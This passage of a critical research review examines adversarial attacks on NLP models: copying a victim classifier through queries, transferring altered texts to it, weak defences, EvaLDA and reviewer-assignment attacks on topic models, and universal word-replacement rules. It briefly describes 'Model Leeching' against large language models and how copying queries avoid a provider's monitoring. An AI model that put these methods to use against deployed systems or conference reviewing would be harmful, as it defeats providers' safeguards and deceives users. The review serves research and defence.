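The copies' accuracies are within 1.3 points of each other, but the share of texts that transfer falls from 47.5% to 27.7%. So an attacker can't use a copy's accuracy to judge how well attacks made on it will transfer, because two models can agree on nearly all ordinary texts and still misclassify different altered ones.

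Differences between tokenizers may explain part of the drop. BERT-large, the most vulnerable of the mismatched victims, splits words the same way as BERT-base, while RoBERTa and XLNet split them differently and so receive a misspelled word as a different set of pieces. Model size evidently matters too, because when the copy was BERT-large and the victim was BERT-base, which use the same tokenizer, only 37.2% of the texts transferred, about as many as from a BERT-base copy to a RoBERTa-base victim.

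When the victim and the attacker's copy were both BERT-large, the rate was 59.3%. He and colleagues conclude from this that more capable models are more vulnerable. One pair of models is weak evidence for that conclusion, and when the copy was a BERT-base, BERT-large was slightly less vulnerable than BERT-base.

### Two defences and what they cost

The first defence changes how sharp the victim's probabilities are by dividing its score for each category by a temperature τ before converting the scores into probabilities. If two categories have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88% at τ = 1, 98% at τ = 0.5 and 60% at τ = 5. At τ = 0 it gets 100%, so the customer in effect receives only a label. The order of the categories never changes, so the victim stays as accurate as before.

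The second defence adds random noise to the probabilities. Strong noise can give the wrong category the highest probability, so the customer gets a wrong answer. The table shows the share of altered texts that misled the victim, with the victim's accuracy in brackets, all for copies made with 1x queries.

| Defence | TP-US | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 (85.5) | 35.5 (95.6) | 47.5 (94.5) | 64.9 (97.1) |
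| Label only (τ = 0) | 40.2 (85.5) | 21.6 (95.6) | 33.0 (94.5) | 51.4 (97.1) |
| Sharper (τ = 0.5) | 50.9 (85.5) | 20.6 (95.6) | 33.1 (94.5) | 61.5 (97.1) |
| Smoother (τ = 5) | 58.7 (85.5) | 36.1 (95.6) | 53.3 (94.5) | 66.7 (97.1) |
| Noise of 0.05 | 55.0 (85.5) | 29.2 (95.6) | 40.3 (94.3) | 64.0 (96.2) |
| Noise of 0.20 | 49.7 (85.4) | 25.4 (95.5) | 35.4 (94.3) | 52.2 (95.4) |
| Noise of 0.50 | 28.3 (63.2) | 16.6 (87.8) | 20.0 (76.4) | 32.8 (62.2) |

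Only the strongest noise brings the rate below a third on every dataset, but no company would want to lose so much accuracy. On TP-US, it cuts the rate from 48.6% to 28.3% but also lowers the service's accuracy from 85.5% to 63.2%. The copy still reaches 82.7%, which makes it more accurate than the noisy service. He et al. suppose that the noisy answers still carry useful information and leave the matter to later work. The copy probably does better because random errors cancel out over its 22,142 training texts, while a customer who wants one review classified gets a single noisy answer.

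The 28.3% is also hard to interpret. At that noise level the victim misclassifies 36.8% of unaltered TP-US reviews, and typos are unlikely to have made it more accurate. He and colleagues may have tested the altered texts on the victim without the noise, or counted only texts it had classified correctly before they were altered. Either way, 28.3% isn't the error rate a user of the noisy service would see.

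He et al. conclude that both the copying and the attack remain effective unless the owner sacrifices the victim's performance. This understates the value of returning only labels, which lowers the attack's success rate by 8 to 15 points without reducing accuracy and works better than noise of 0.20 on all four datasets. It's still a partial defence at best, because between a fifth and a half of the altered texts would fool the victim, and customers who need confidence scores would lose them. Smoothing the probabilities is a mistake, at least on these figures, because it made the attack stronger on every dataset.

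Small differences in this table may not be reliable. Noise of 0.05 appears to raise the rate on TP-US from 48.6% to 55.0%, and it's hard to see why slightly worse information would help the attacker that much. If the rates vary by several points from one training run to the next, a gap of two or three points between conditions isn't evidence of a real difference.

### Does the copying itself help?

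He and colleagues ran all four attacks on copies of the victim. Adv-BERT's high rates therefore support the claim that texts crafted with gradients transfer better than texts crafted by the other methods. The preprint presents these rates as confirmation that a faithful copy makes the victim more vulnerable, but testing that would require running Adv-BERT on a BERT model trained without the victim's answers, and the preprint includes no such surrogate.

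That test would have been easy to run for the two sentiment victims. Amazon reviews come with star ratings, so an attacker could train a sentiment classifier on the same reviews without querying the victim. If adversarial texts made with that classifier misled the Yelp victim 30% of the time, the 520,000 queries would have raised the success rate by about five percentage points. Copying is probably worth more for the topic victims, because news articles don't come labelled with the ten topics of the Blog dataset, so somebody has to supply those labels.

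The results do contain some indirect evidence. The labels-only defence comes closest to the missing test, because the Yelp victim's labels are right about 95% of the time on its own test set and may be close to those the star ratings would give. Without the probabilities, the rate on Yelp fell from 35.5% to 21.6%. So the probabilities seem to convey something about the victim's particular weaknesses, but more than half of the effect remains without them. The improvement from 1x to 5x is weaker evidence, because a surrogate trained on five times as many star ratings would presumably have improved too.

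A comparison with the transfer tests of Lv and colleagues also suggests, though only weakly, that copying the victim helps. They crafted texts on a WordCNN and a WordLSTM trained for Yelp, with no copying involved, and BERT misclassified 8.7% and 9.6% of them, respectively. TextFooler's texts from the copy misled BERT 17.3% of the time. The copy may have done better because it had learned from the victim, or simply because it was also a BERT model. The two papers also used different attacks and victims.

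*Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (Nizar and Kobren, 2020) does include an attack that needs no copy, although it is for question answering. The victim is a BERT model that reads a paragraph and picks out the words that answer a question. Its F1 score, which measures how much its answer overlaps with the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100, was 89.9 before any attack. The attacks add distracting words to the end of the paragraph.

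They first ran an existing attack, AddAny, on a copy of the victim. AddAny stops once the copy's best answer shares no words with the correct one. It lowered the copy's F1 to 9.7 but the victim's only to 68.3. At this stage, the attacker did better without a copy. AddSent, a rule-based attack that writes a misleading sentence, lowered the victim's F1 to 53.2.

Nizar and Kobren then changed the stopping rule so that the attack continues until each of the copy's k best answers is completely wrong. The copy's F1 stayed about the same, at 10.9, but the victim's fell to 42.4. An attack that stops at the first success tends to exploit quirks of the copy that the victim doesn't share, and continuing past that point selects for weaknesses that both have. With copies made from random words instead of Wikipedia paragraphs, the new rule brought the victim's F1 down to 52.2, barely better than AddSent.

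For comparison, AddAny with full access to a BERT victim lowers the victim's F1 to 5.9, so even the improved attack is much weaker than one that uses the victim itself. How well copying worked also depended on the task. When some of the paragraphs in the victim's training data contained no answer, the victim gave no answer to most of the randomly generated questions, and the copy reached an F1 of only 57.9.

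### When copying saves queries

An attacker who copies the victim pays for all the queries in advance, and one who uses TextFooler pays for each text. Lv and colleagues measured an average of 502.1 queries per text for TextFooler against BERT on Yelp. At the 1x budget, then, the copy pays for itself after

520,000 / 502.1 ≈ 1,036 texts

and anyone with fewer texts to attack would use fewer queries by attacking the victim directly. If the alternative is BufferSearch, at 347.4 queries per text, the figure rises to about 1,497.

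This comparison is rough, since the numbers come from two papers with different victims and different ways of altering a text. It also treats the two attacks as equally successful, which favors the copy. TextFooler reduced the Yelp victim's accuracy to 0.6%, so nearly every text succeeded, while the texts from the copy succeeded 35.5% of the time. An attacker who wants about 1,036 successes would need to craft some 2,900 texts on the copy. That may not bother a spammer, who can write as many messages as they like. But someone who needs to get one particular text past a filter would be much better off with 500 queries and near-certain success than with a single try that works 35.5% of the time.

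The break-even point also depends on how many queries the copy needs, and 1x is a convention of the experiments. Using a tenth of the Yelp queries gave a copy with 92.39% accuracy and would lower the break-even point to about 104 texts. But He and colleagues don't report how well adversarial texts transfer from that copy, and the results on different architectures show that transfer can't be judged from accuracy alone. For Blog, where 1x is 7,098 queries, the break-even point would be only about 14 texts if attacking a blog post directly took as many queries as attacking a Yelp review.

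The number of queries may also matter less to an attacker than whether the provider detects them. TextFooler sends hundreds of versions of one text, which is the pattern that stateful monitors look for. The copying queries in He and colleagues' experiments are ordinary reviews or articles, and an attacker need not send any of them twice. A provider might notice the volume, and Chen, He and colleagues give the risk of an alarm and a banned account as a reason to limit it. Yet an attacker who sends half a million reviews may look like a large new customer, which the provider would welcome. Random word sequences like those used by Krishna and colleagues would be easier to recognise, but Krishna and colleagues report that their two defences stopped only naive attackers.

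The same method can be used against large language models. Mindgard, which writes about attacks on AI systems, describes an attack called Model Leeching in an undated article. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model answer in a strict format, collects its answers to questions from a standard reading-comprehension dataset, uses them to make a copy, and refines attacks on the copy where the provider can't see them. The collected answers are text without probabilities. If the same is true for classification, the attacker has only labels, as in He and colleagues' labels-only condition, where fewer of the altered texts transferred.

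## Wang et al. (2022): transfer attacks on topic models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Examples Can Efficiently Fool Topic Models*, applied transfer attacks to models that estimate what a text is about instead of sorting it into one category. The paper is the second of the two on transfer attacks that Lv and colleagues cite. Three of its five authors also worked on BufferSearch, so the later complaint that such attacks share the drawbacks of learned salience partly criticizes their own method.

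*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the 2022 attack in two sentences, without datasets or success rates. It credits Wang et al. with showing that adversarial texts transfer between topic models, and with improving the transfer by using a generator to produce the texts and searching for the best surrogate ensemble. *EvaLDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, describes the mechanics of an earlier attack more clearly, but that attack needs full access to the victim, unlike a transfer attack.

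### How LDA finds the topics of a text

Wang et al. study topic models, and EvaLDA is named after the standard topic modelling method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. One topic might give high probabilities to "court", "judge" and "trial", and another to "patient" and "dose". Training finds the topics from the words that tend to occur together, without anyone defining them in advance, and people can name them afterwards.

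LDA treats a document as a mixture of topics, say 60% law, 30% medicine and 10% everything else. It assumes that each word comes from randomly drawing a topic from the document's mixture, then randomly drawing a word from that topic. For a new document, the model keeps its topics fixed and infers the mixture from the words.

EvaLDA attacks models that do this by collapsed Gibbs sampling. The sampler goes through the document many times and reassigns each word to a topic at random. The probability of assigning word w to topic k is proportional to

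φₖ(w) × (Nₖ + α) / (N + Kα)

Here φₖ(w) is the probability of w in topic k, Nₖ is the number of words in the document currently assigned to that topic, N is the length of the document, K is the number of topics, and α is a small constant that keeps every topic possible. After enough passes, the second factor gives θₖ, topic k's share of the document.

Suppose "trial" is equally likely in the law and medicine topics, and the document has 40 words assigned to law and 10 to medicine. If those are the only two topics, the model assigns "trial" to law about 80% of the time. Each assignment depends on the others, so an attacker who replaces a few words may also change the topics assigned to the remaining words.

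### A share to raise instead of a label to flip

An attack on a classifier either changes the label or fails. With a topic model, the attacker chooses a topic and tries to raise or lower its share. Zhou and colleagues write the aim of a promotion attack as

Q = θₖ(X′) − θₖ(X)

and reverse the sign for demotion. They also measure the change in rank, where the topic with the largest share comes first. Their main example is a conference that uses LDA to match papers with reviewers. An author who promotes the speciality of a friendly reviewer may get that reviewer.

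This aim is more specific than that of most attacks in the previous sections, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label. For images, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* reports that making a second model predict one chosen class is much harder than causing any error. The same may hold for topic models, but this is an inference from image data.

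### EvaLDA's optimisation problem

EvaLDA maximises Q while keeping each replacement within a distance σ of the original word and replacing at most a fraction κ of the document's words.

Zhou et al. present a proof that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in manageable time as documents grow. They compare it with the known NP-hard problem of choosing at most C of d items to minimize a function f of the choice. The items correspond to word positions, C to the number of words the attack may replace, and f to the effect of the best replacements at the chosen positions. Choosing the positions is difficult because the value of one replacement can depend on the others.

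As written, the proof has a gap. It shows that the attack has the form of the known problem, but a proof of hardness must turn every case of the known problem into an attack on some LDA model. Zhou and colleagues don't show that an LDA model exists for every possible f. Trying every choice is still infeasible. A 3,211-word document, the average length in one of their test sets, has about 5 × 10⁷⁶ possible choices of 32 words, or 1% of the text, before picking any replacements.

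### Estimating the effect of one word

Even testing a single replacement is slow, because the sampler has to process the whole document again. In the experiments it made 500 passes per document. EvaLDA replaces this with a formula. It imagines a simpler sampler that reassigns all words at once, uses average counts instead of random ones, and starts with equal shares for all topics. After t passes, the estimated share of topic k is

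θₖ ≈ (1/K) × ( Σᵥ nᵥ φₖ(v) / N )ᵗ

where nᵥ is the number of times word v occurs. The expression in brackets is the average probability that topic k gives to the document's words. Zhou et al. call this a surrogate procedure, but it isn't a surrogate model in the sense of a transfer attack, since it uses the victim's own φ.

Under this formula, replacing one occurrence of w with w′ changes the sum by φₖ(w′) − φₖ(w), so the best replacement is the permitted word with the largest difference. EvaLDA drops stop words, scores every permitted replacement for each remaining word, and makes the highest-scoring replacements until it reaches the limit. The exact problem is hard because it requires choosing the replacements jointly, which EvaLDA avoids by treating their effects as independent.

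The estimate also ignores competition between topics. Suppose a new word has a probability of 0.010 in the target topic, which holds 2% of the document, and 0.005 in another topic that holds 40%. EvaLDA may choose the word because 0.010 is high. The real sampler compares 0.010 × 0.02 with 0.005 × 0.40, so it would assign the word to the target topic only about 9% of the time, even if these were the only two topics.

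Zhou and colleagues tried values of t from 1 to 6, got similar results, and took this as a sign of robustness. But the published formula made similar results almost inevitable. Raising two positive numbers to the same power doesn't change which is larger, so every t selects the same replacements. Any differences must have come from elsewhere, most likely the random sampling used to measure the result.

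### What EvaLDA achieved

The experiments used NIPS, a collection of machine-learning papers, and AP, a collection of Associated Press news stories that average 192 words. The models had 120 topics for NIPS and 75 for AP. Each test attacked 50 randomly chosen documents. By default, EvaLDA replaced up to 1% of the words in a NIPS paper to promote its tenth-ranked topic, and up to 2% in an AP story to promote its sixth-ranked topic.

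| Documents | Source of replacements | Change in rank | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS | Synonyms | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| NIPS | Nearby word vectors | 2.60 | 1.7 |
| NIPS | Both | 2.60 | 1.7 |
| AP | Synonyms | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| AP | Nearby word vectors | 0.89 | 2.3 |
| AP | Both | 0.93 | 2.3 |

On NIPS, the target topic rose from tenth place to between seventh and eighth. Most of that effect disappears when the attack can use only dictionary synonyms. Words that merely appear in similar contexts also have similar word vectors, and EvaLDA's limit is permissive, accepting a cosine similarity as low as 0.4. TextFooler and BufferSearch set stricter limits, although the papers use different word vectors, so the thresholds aren't strictly comparable.

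Zhou et al.'s example of a successful attack has this problem. In a 111-word report on a homicide trial, EvaLDA replaces "testimony" with "conviction" and "judge" with "prosecutor". The target topic rises from tenth to fourth, and its share from 2.04% to 13.27%. Two words make up less than 2% of the text, so the sampler must also have moved other words to the topic. But in the altered report, a witness's conviction came on Thursday afternoon, and the judge is called a prosecutor. A reader would notice nothing odd in the grammar and come away with false facts, so it is hard to say that the attack keeps the meaning.

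The comparison with simpler methods is also flawed. The test is meant to measure how well each method promotes a target topic, but two of the four baselines replace the words most closely related to that topic, which should normally lower its share. The reported changes are absolute values, so a fall of three places counts the same as a rise of three. One of these two baselines, which uses random replacements, scored well on AP, but it may have done so by pushing the topic down.

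Rank is also an uneven measure. EvaLDA raised a topic's share by about the same amount whatever its starting rank, but lower-ranked topics climbed more places, presumably because their shares are closer together.

### Removing access to the victim

EvaLDA needs φ, the full table of word probabilities in the victim's topics. Zhou and colleagues call the attack a worst-case analysis and leave open whether it would work without access to φ. They also leave open whether it works on models that use variational inference, a common alternative to Gibbs sampling for fitting LDA, and suggest transferring an attack to them from a model that uses Gibbs sampling.

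The simplest transfer attack would be to train one's own LDA model, run EvaLDA on it unchanged, and submit the result. Wang et al. added the generator and the ensemble search. For images, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* describes a generator as a network that the attacker trains against a surrogate and then uses to alter a new input in a single pass. An ensemble of topic models could screen out word associations that arose by chance in one training run. The attacker can compare ensembles on other models of their own, but finding the one that works best against the victim would take queries, as with the selectors in Explain2Attack.

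Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023), in *No more Reviewer #2*, do report how well an attack transfers to an unseen LDA system. They attacked Autobid, open-source software that helped assign reviewers for the 2017 and 2018 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their simulation used 32 real submissions and a committee of 165 reviewers. An attacker who knew the software and public facts about the conference, but had neither the trained model nor its training data, could get a chosen reviewer assigned in up to 90% of cases and a reviewer removed in up to 81%.

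Those are the best rates, and the attacker had more freedom than EvaLDA allows. Besides swapping synonyms, the attacker could add generated text or hide words in the document file where a reader would not see them. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that single words usually have little weight in LDA, so an attacker has to change fairly many of them. Their results therefore show that attacks on LDA can transfer, but not that replacing 1% of the words would be enough.

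### What helps or hinders transfer between topic models

LDA ignores word order and uses only word counts. That should make transfer easier than between a WordCNN and BERT, which combine words in quite different ways. Two LDA models trained on similar texts should also learn many of the same associations, such as "judge" with "court". Eisenhofer and colleagues found their attack robust to variations in the training data, which supports this. Most of what follows is inferred from how LDA works, without a comparable experiment to support it.

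A replacement word can't count towards the target if it isn't in the victim's vocabulary, because the victim has no topic probabilities for it. The AP model's vocabulary had 10,473 words and the NIPS model's had 27,176, so a technical term that works on one may not work on the other. Preprocessing can also undo a replacement. Autobid reduces words to their stems, so swapping "review" for "reviewing" would change nothing.

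The victim's owner chooses the number of topics, and the attacker has to guess it. According to *Topic Modelling Black Box Optimization* (Akramov, Khamatullin and colleagues, 2025), this number strongly affects both how well an LDA model fits its data and how easily people can interpret it. A surrogate with 20 topics might have a single topic for neuroscience, while a victim with 120 has separate topics for vision, memory and brain imaging. Words that promote the surrogate's neuroscience topic could then spread over the victim's three topics and raise none of them very far.

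Even when two models have the same number of topics, their topics may not correspond. Topic 57 in one model has no connection with topic 57 in another, because training numbers the topics arbitrarily. An attacker has to match topics by their most probable words, and some topics may have no counterpart. Classifiers don't have this problem because the surrogate and the victim share the same labels, such as "positive".

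Reviewer assignment partly avoids the problem of topic numbering. Autobid scores a reviewer by multiplying the reviewer's share of each topic by the paper's share and adding the products. If a reviewer's past papers are 80% topic A and 20% topic B, and the submission is 30% A and 70% B, the score is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Shifting the submission to 60% A raises the score to 0.56. Renumbering the topics changes neither score. The attacker can therefore make the submission resemble the reviewer's published papers, which are the same whichever model is used, instead of targeting a numbered topic.

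The attacker still has to get the target reviewer ranked above the others. If two reviewers work on similar subjects, moving the submission towards their field raises both their scores, so a surrogate that separates them poorly may promote the wrong one. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) avoids this problem by having the reviewer cooperate. The attack selects which papers represent the reviewer and edits the submission's abstract, and its success rates were generally high even for reviewers who did not work on topics similar to the submission's.

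Random sampling makes transfer harder to measure. A Gibbs sampler can give the same document slightly different topic shares on two runs, and low-ranked topics may swap ranks even without an attack. A fair test would run the victim model several times on both the original and the altered text, and record the direction of each change rather than its absolute value.

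## Yuan et al. (2021): which text classifiers share weaknesses

Topic models lack a systematic test of what helps or hinders transfer, but Yuan and colleagues presented one for text classifiers in 2021 at EMNLP, a language processing conference. They crafted adversarial texts on each of 63 classifiers and tried them on the others. They used the results to choose a surrogate ensemble, which they then used to compile a list of word replacements that mislead many classifiers.

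### How the comparison works

Sixty of the classifiers are LSTMs, CNNs or bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), which also process the text backwards. They have one, two or four layers, and some CNNs have six. Each combination of architecture and depth comes in six versions. Four process whole words and start from different word vectors, which are either random or taken from the public sets GloVe, word2vec or fastText. The fifth processes single characters, and the sixth combines words and characters, using vectors from a pretrained language model called ELMo. The other three classifiers are BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a variant of BERT with fewer parameters. All three split rarer words into pieces.

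Yuan and colleagues used the MR film reviews and the AG News articles. They attacked 1,000 texts on each classifier and randomly picked 500 of the altered texts that misled it. They then measured the transfer rate to every other classifier, which is the share of those 500 texts that misled that classifier too. They repeated this with two attacks that take synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. PWWS replaces words in order of salience, much like TextFooler. GA keeps a population of altered texts and improves it by recombining the texts and changing them at random.

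Some classifiers are easier to mislead than others, whichever surrogate is used. To allow for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each classifier twice from different random starting values and measured the transfer rate between the two copies, which they call the base rate. If attacks built on a surrogate mislead one victim 70% of the time and another 50%, but the victims' base rates are 90% and 60%, the surrogate shares more weaknesses with the second victim.

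They then changed one feature of the surrogate at a time. For a two-layer LSTM victim with random word vectors, they tested architecture with a BiLSTM and a CNN of the same depth, also with random vectors. They tested embeddings with two-layer LSTMs that used GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. They tested tokenization by changing the input from words to characters, and capacity by changing the number of layers. The table shows how far the transfer rate moved from the base rate on average, in percentage points.

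| Feature changed | AG News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG News, GA | MR, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but only the PWWS results strongly support it, because the bottom three features differ by a point or less with GA. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generating Universal Language Adversarial Examples by Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) suggest that GA's random changes keep it from exploiting the quirks of one surrogate. They also note that GA has lower base rates, which limits how much any feature can affect them.

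Pretraining also partly confounds the tokenization result. Every classifier that combines words and characters uses ELMo, so comparing one with a word-based classifier changes both the pretraining and the tokenizer. Only the comparison between word-based and character-based classifiers, both with random vectors, isolates tokenization. The test alone can't isolate the effect of tokenizers that use pieces of words, because only the BERT family has them, and it also differs from the grid in architecture and pretraining.

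### Transfer is not symmetric

The next table gives the plain transfer rates, in per cent, for PWWS on AG News. Each row is a type of surrogate and each column a type of victim.

| | LSTM | BiLSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| BiLSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that transfer is asymmetric. The asymmetry comes from the BERT family. Adversarial texts made to fool BERT-family models mislead LSTMs almost twice as often as texts made to fool LSTMs mislead BERT-family models. Among the three older architectures, transfer is nearly symmetric, and no pair differs by more than about a point between the two directions.

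Grouping the same classifiers by their input gives a clearer view of tokenization and pretraining.

| | Words, GloVe | Characters | ELMo | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, GloVe | 50.3 | 21.9 | 33.6 | 17.4 |
| Characters | 23.3 | 38.6 | 30.0 | 18.6 |
| ELMo | 37.9 | 25.6 | 67.9 | 21.6 |
| BERT family | 32.9 | 32.8 | 40.8 | 39.6 |

Yuan et al. observe that adversarial texts generated on BERT-family models transfer slightly worse than others. I think the worst case matters more for an attacker who doesn't know the victim. BERT-family surrogates never fall below 32.8% against any group of victims, while every other type of surrogate falls to between 16% and 22% against the BERT family.

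Transfer between types was occasionally higher than transfer within a type, although Yuan et al. also say it never is. Texts from the BERT family misled ELMo classifiers slightly more often than they misled the BERT family, and GloVe surrogates worked better than word2vec surrogates against word2vec victims.

Yuan and colleagues think the BERT family resists transferred attacks because it was pretrained on a lot of text and because it bases its predictions on more of the words, so changing a few has less effect. They illustrate the second point with a single headline about Hewlett-Packard, where most of the classifiers rely on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while the BERT family spreads the weight more evenly. The explanation is plausible, but one headline can't establish it.

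The amount of pretraining data doesn't fully explain how easily a model is misled either. In Yuan and colleagues' full list of pairs, adversarial texts made against a two-layer LSTM with word2vec vectors misled BERT 12% of the time, RoBERTa 17% and ALBERT 19%. RoBERTa had far more pretraining text than BERT, yet it was easier to mislead.

### Choosing an ensemble with a genetic algorithm

An attacker who can't tell which surrogate resembles the victim can attack several at once. Yuan and colleagues average the surrogates' scores for each label and run PWWS or GA against the average. The surrogates have equal weight, unlike in SEP-Attack. The attacker still has to choose which classifiers to include, and 63 classifiers can form about 68 million groups of six.

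Yuan and colleagues search these groups with a genetic algorithm. A candidate solution is a set S of m classifiers, where m is fixed in advance. Its fitness is

f(S) = (1/|T|) Σₜ maxₛ minₐ r(s, t, a)

where T is the whole pool, t is a victim from the pool, s is a member of S other than t, a is one of the two attacks, and r(s, t, a) is the transfer rate from s to t. For each victim, the formula takes the lower of the two attacks' rates, picks the member with the highest result, and averages these over all victims.

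Fitness is therefore higher for ensembles whose members complement each other. Suppose surrogate A misleads two victims 50% and 20% of the time, and B misleads them 30% and 40% of the time. Together they score (50 + 40)/2 = 45%, compared with 35% for either alone. Adding a near-copy of A would hardly raise the score.

The search starts with random sets of classifiers. It picks pairs of sets, favouring those with high fitness, merges each pair, and draws m classifiers at random from the merged set to make a new candidate. It sometimes replaces one member with another classifier from the pool, and it stops after a fixed number of rounds. Scoring a candidate only requires looking up transfer rates Yuan and colleagues had already measured, so a computer could probably also have checked every group of six.

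The paper reports the ensembles' transfer rates only in a graph. Ensembles beat single surrogates, and sometimes even the average base rate, which is the rate for surrogates built exactly like the victim. Adding members beyond six helped less. In most cases the algorithm's ensembles also beat those chosen by a senior researcher, who started with the best single surrogate and added classifiers that differed from it. Yuan and colleagues did not attack all 63 classifiers together because it would have taken too much computation, so it is unknown how much better the full set would transfer than an ensemble of six.

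The comparison with the researcher is biased towards the algorithm because Yuan and colleagues tested each ensemble on the pool's remaining classifiers, and fitness is calculated from transfer rates to those same classifiers. A fairer test would have set some victims aside before the search. Fitness also measures the best member for each victim separately, while the attack crafts a single text against the average of all members, so high fitness does not guarantee that the ensemble's attacks will transfer well.

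The choice of ensemble also depends on the pool's composition. Forty of the 63 classifiers process whole words, ten process characters and three belong to the BERT family, so the BERT family accounts for less than 5% of the fitness score. This may be why the six-classifier ensemble for PWWS on AG News has three word-based classifiers, two with ELMo and one RoBERTa, but no character-based classifier. An attacker who expects a BERT-like victim would do better to give the BERT family more weight in the score.

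### Word-replacement rules

Yuan and colleagues also wanted to reduce the ensemble's weaknesses to a list that an attacker could apply without running any model. Each rule says that in a text with label y, the attacker should replace word w with w′. To score a rule, they go through the training texts that have label y and contain w, make the replacement in each, and average the change in the ensemble's scores:

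h(y, w → w′) = average of { g_y(X) − g_y(X′) + Σ [g_z(X′) − g_z(X)] }

Here g_y is the ensemble's score for label y, and the sum covers every other label z. The paper describes this as estimating the change in log-likelihood. If replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" lowered the positive score by 1.5 and raised the negative score by 1.5, that text would contribute 3.0.

The formula resembles TextFooler's formula for ranking words, except that it measures the effect of replacing a word instead of deleting it, uses the ensemble instead of the victim, and averages over many texts. The rules are thus a form of salience learned from a surrogate ensemble. The attacker applies the highest-scoring rule to a text, then the next, until the altered share of the text reaches a limit, which was 30% of the words in the experiments.

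For comparison, Yuan and colleagues made a second list of rules without using any classifier. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than chance would predict. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with the average number of queries in brackets. Neither list uses queries, according to the paper.

| Texts and victims | Ensemble rules | PMI rules | PWWS | GA |
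|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 | 69.0 | 39.6 | 69.1 (175.6) | 82.4 (380.6) |
| AG News, BERT | 33.0 | 19.7 | 33.2 (178.2) | 65.5 (498.2) |
| MR, all 63 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 92.0 (97.6) | 95.8 (130.5) |
| MR, BERT | 58.3 | 45.1 | 78.5 (98.2) | 92.8 (167.4) |

Yuan et al. describe the ensemble rules as comparable to both query-based attacks, PWWS and GA. The rules are comparable to PWWS on average across all 63 victims, but against BERT, GA outperforms them by more than 30 points on both datasets. The average doesn't show this gap because most of the victims are LSTMs and CNNs.

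The claim that the attack makes no queries also needs checking. Without feedback, an attacker should change the same words whatever the victim is. But in Yuan and colleagues' earlier version, the rules changed 8.4% of the words in MR reviews for word-based victims and 11.1% for the BERT family. This may be because the averages cover only the texts that misled each victim. Alternatively, the program may have stopped making changes as soon as the victim's label was wrong, which would require a query after every change.

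The earlier version used the ensemble that the senior researcher had picked, and its rules succeeded 62.7% of the time on AG News and 86.8% on MR. The later rise to 69.0% and 87.7% may not be due to the genetic algorithm. The PMI rules, which involve no ensemble, improved by 10.6 and 11.0 points between the two versions, so something else in the experiment must have changed.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the process for natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They tested the rules on three classifiers outside the pool. The rules succeeded 72.4%, 73.8% and 68.4% of the time, while TextFooler, using about 24 queries per text, succeeded 72.9%, 75.8% and 67.7% of the time. This is better evidence of transfer than the tests inside the pool, although TextFooler's rates are low compared with its rates against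 film-review classifiers in other papers.

### Do the rules reveal bias in the training data?

Yuan and colleagues infer that the rules expose biases in the training data. In MR, for example, one rule replaces "toilet" with "bathroom" in negative reviews, much like Lv and colleagues' "loo" example. According to the PMI values, "toilet" occurs only in negative reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones. Mentioning a bathroom doesn't indicate that a film is good, so a classifier that learns this association has learned an accident of the dataset.

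The PMI rules support this explanation for MR. They use only word counts and still succeed 79.0% of the time, so the ensemble adds less than nine points. On AG News the ensemble adds almost 30 points, so word counts explain much less there. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the ensemble also uses the context around a word.

Some of these biases probably rest on very few reviews. The paper's PMI values fit base-2 logarithms with a constant added. If that is how they were calculated, "harrowing" occurs six times as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, a ratio that seven occurrences would be enough to produce. Because all 63 classifiers learned from the same training set, they could all have learned the same chance pattern. Classifiers trained on other film reviews might not share it, and testing the rules on them would show whether the bias is specific to MR or common to film reviews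 in general. The tests on natural language inference used new architectures, but the paper doesn't describe changing the training data in this way.

A rule can also work because the replacement is unfamiliar. One rule turns "glorious" into "splendiferous", whose PMI is zero for both labels, which suggests that it never occurs in the training reviews. The paper's analysis of the Hewlett-Packard headline also supports this explanation. It tests eight replacements for "Storage" on twelve one-layer word-based classifiers. In each classifier, five of the replacements, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", have the same effect to two decimal places. These words are probably missing from the vocabulary, so the classifier treats them all as the same unknown word. The effects differ in character-based classifiers, which can still process the letters. This would help explain why tokenization matters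 so much for transfer.

Shared pretraining is another possible cause. Adversarial examples made for one classifier that uses ELMo fool another 67.9% of the time, even though the group includes LSTMs and CNNs of different depths. The rate is 45.7% among word-based classifiers with random vectors, so classifiers can share weaknesses without pretraining, but pretraining may well add to them. ELMo's different tokenization could explain part of the gap, although character-based classifiers, which also share a tokenizer, reach only 38.6%.

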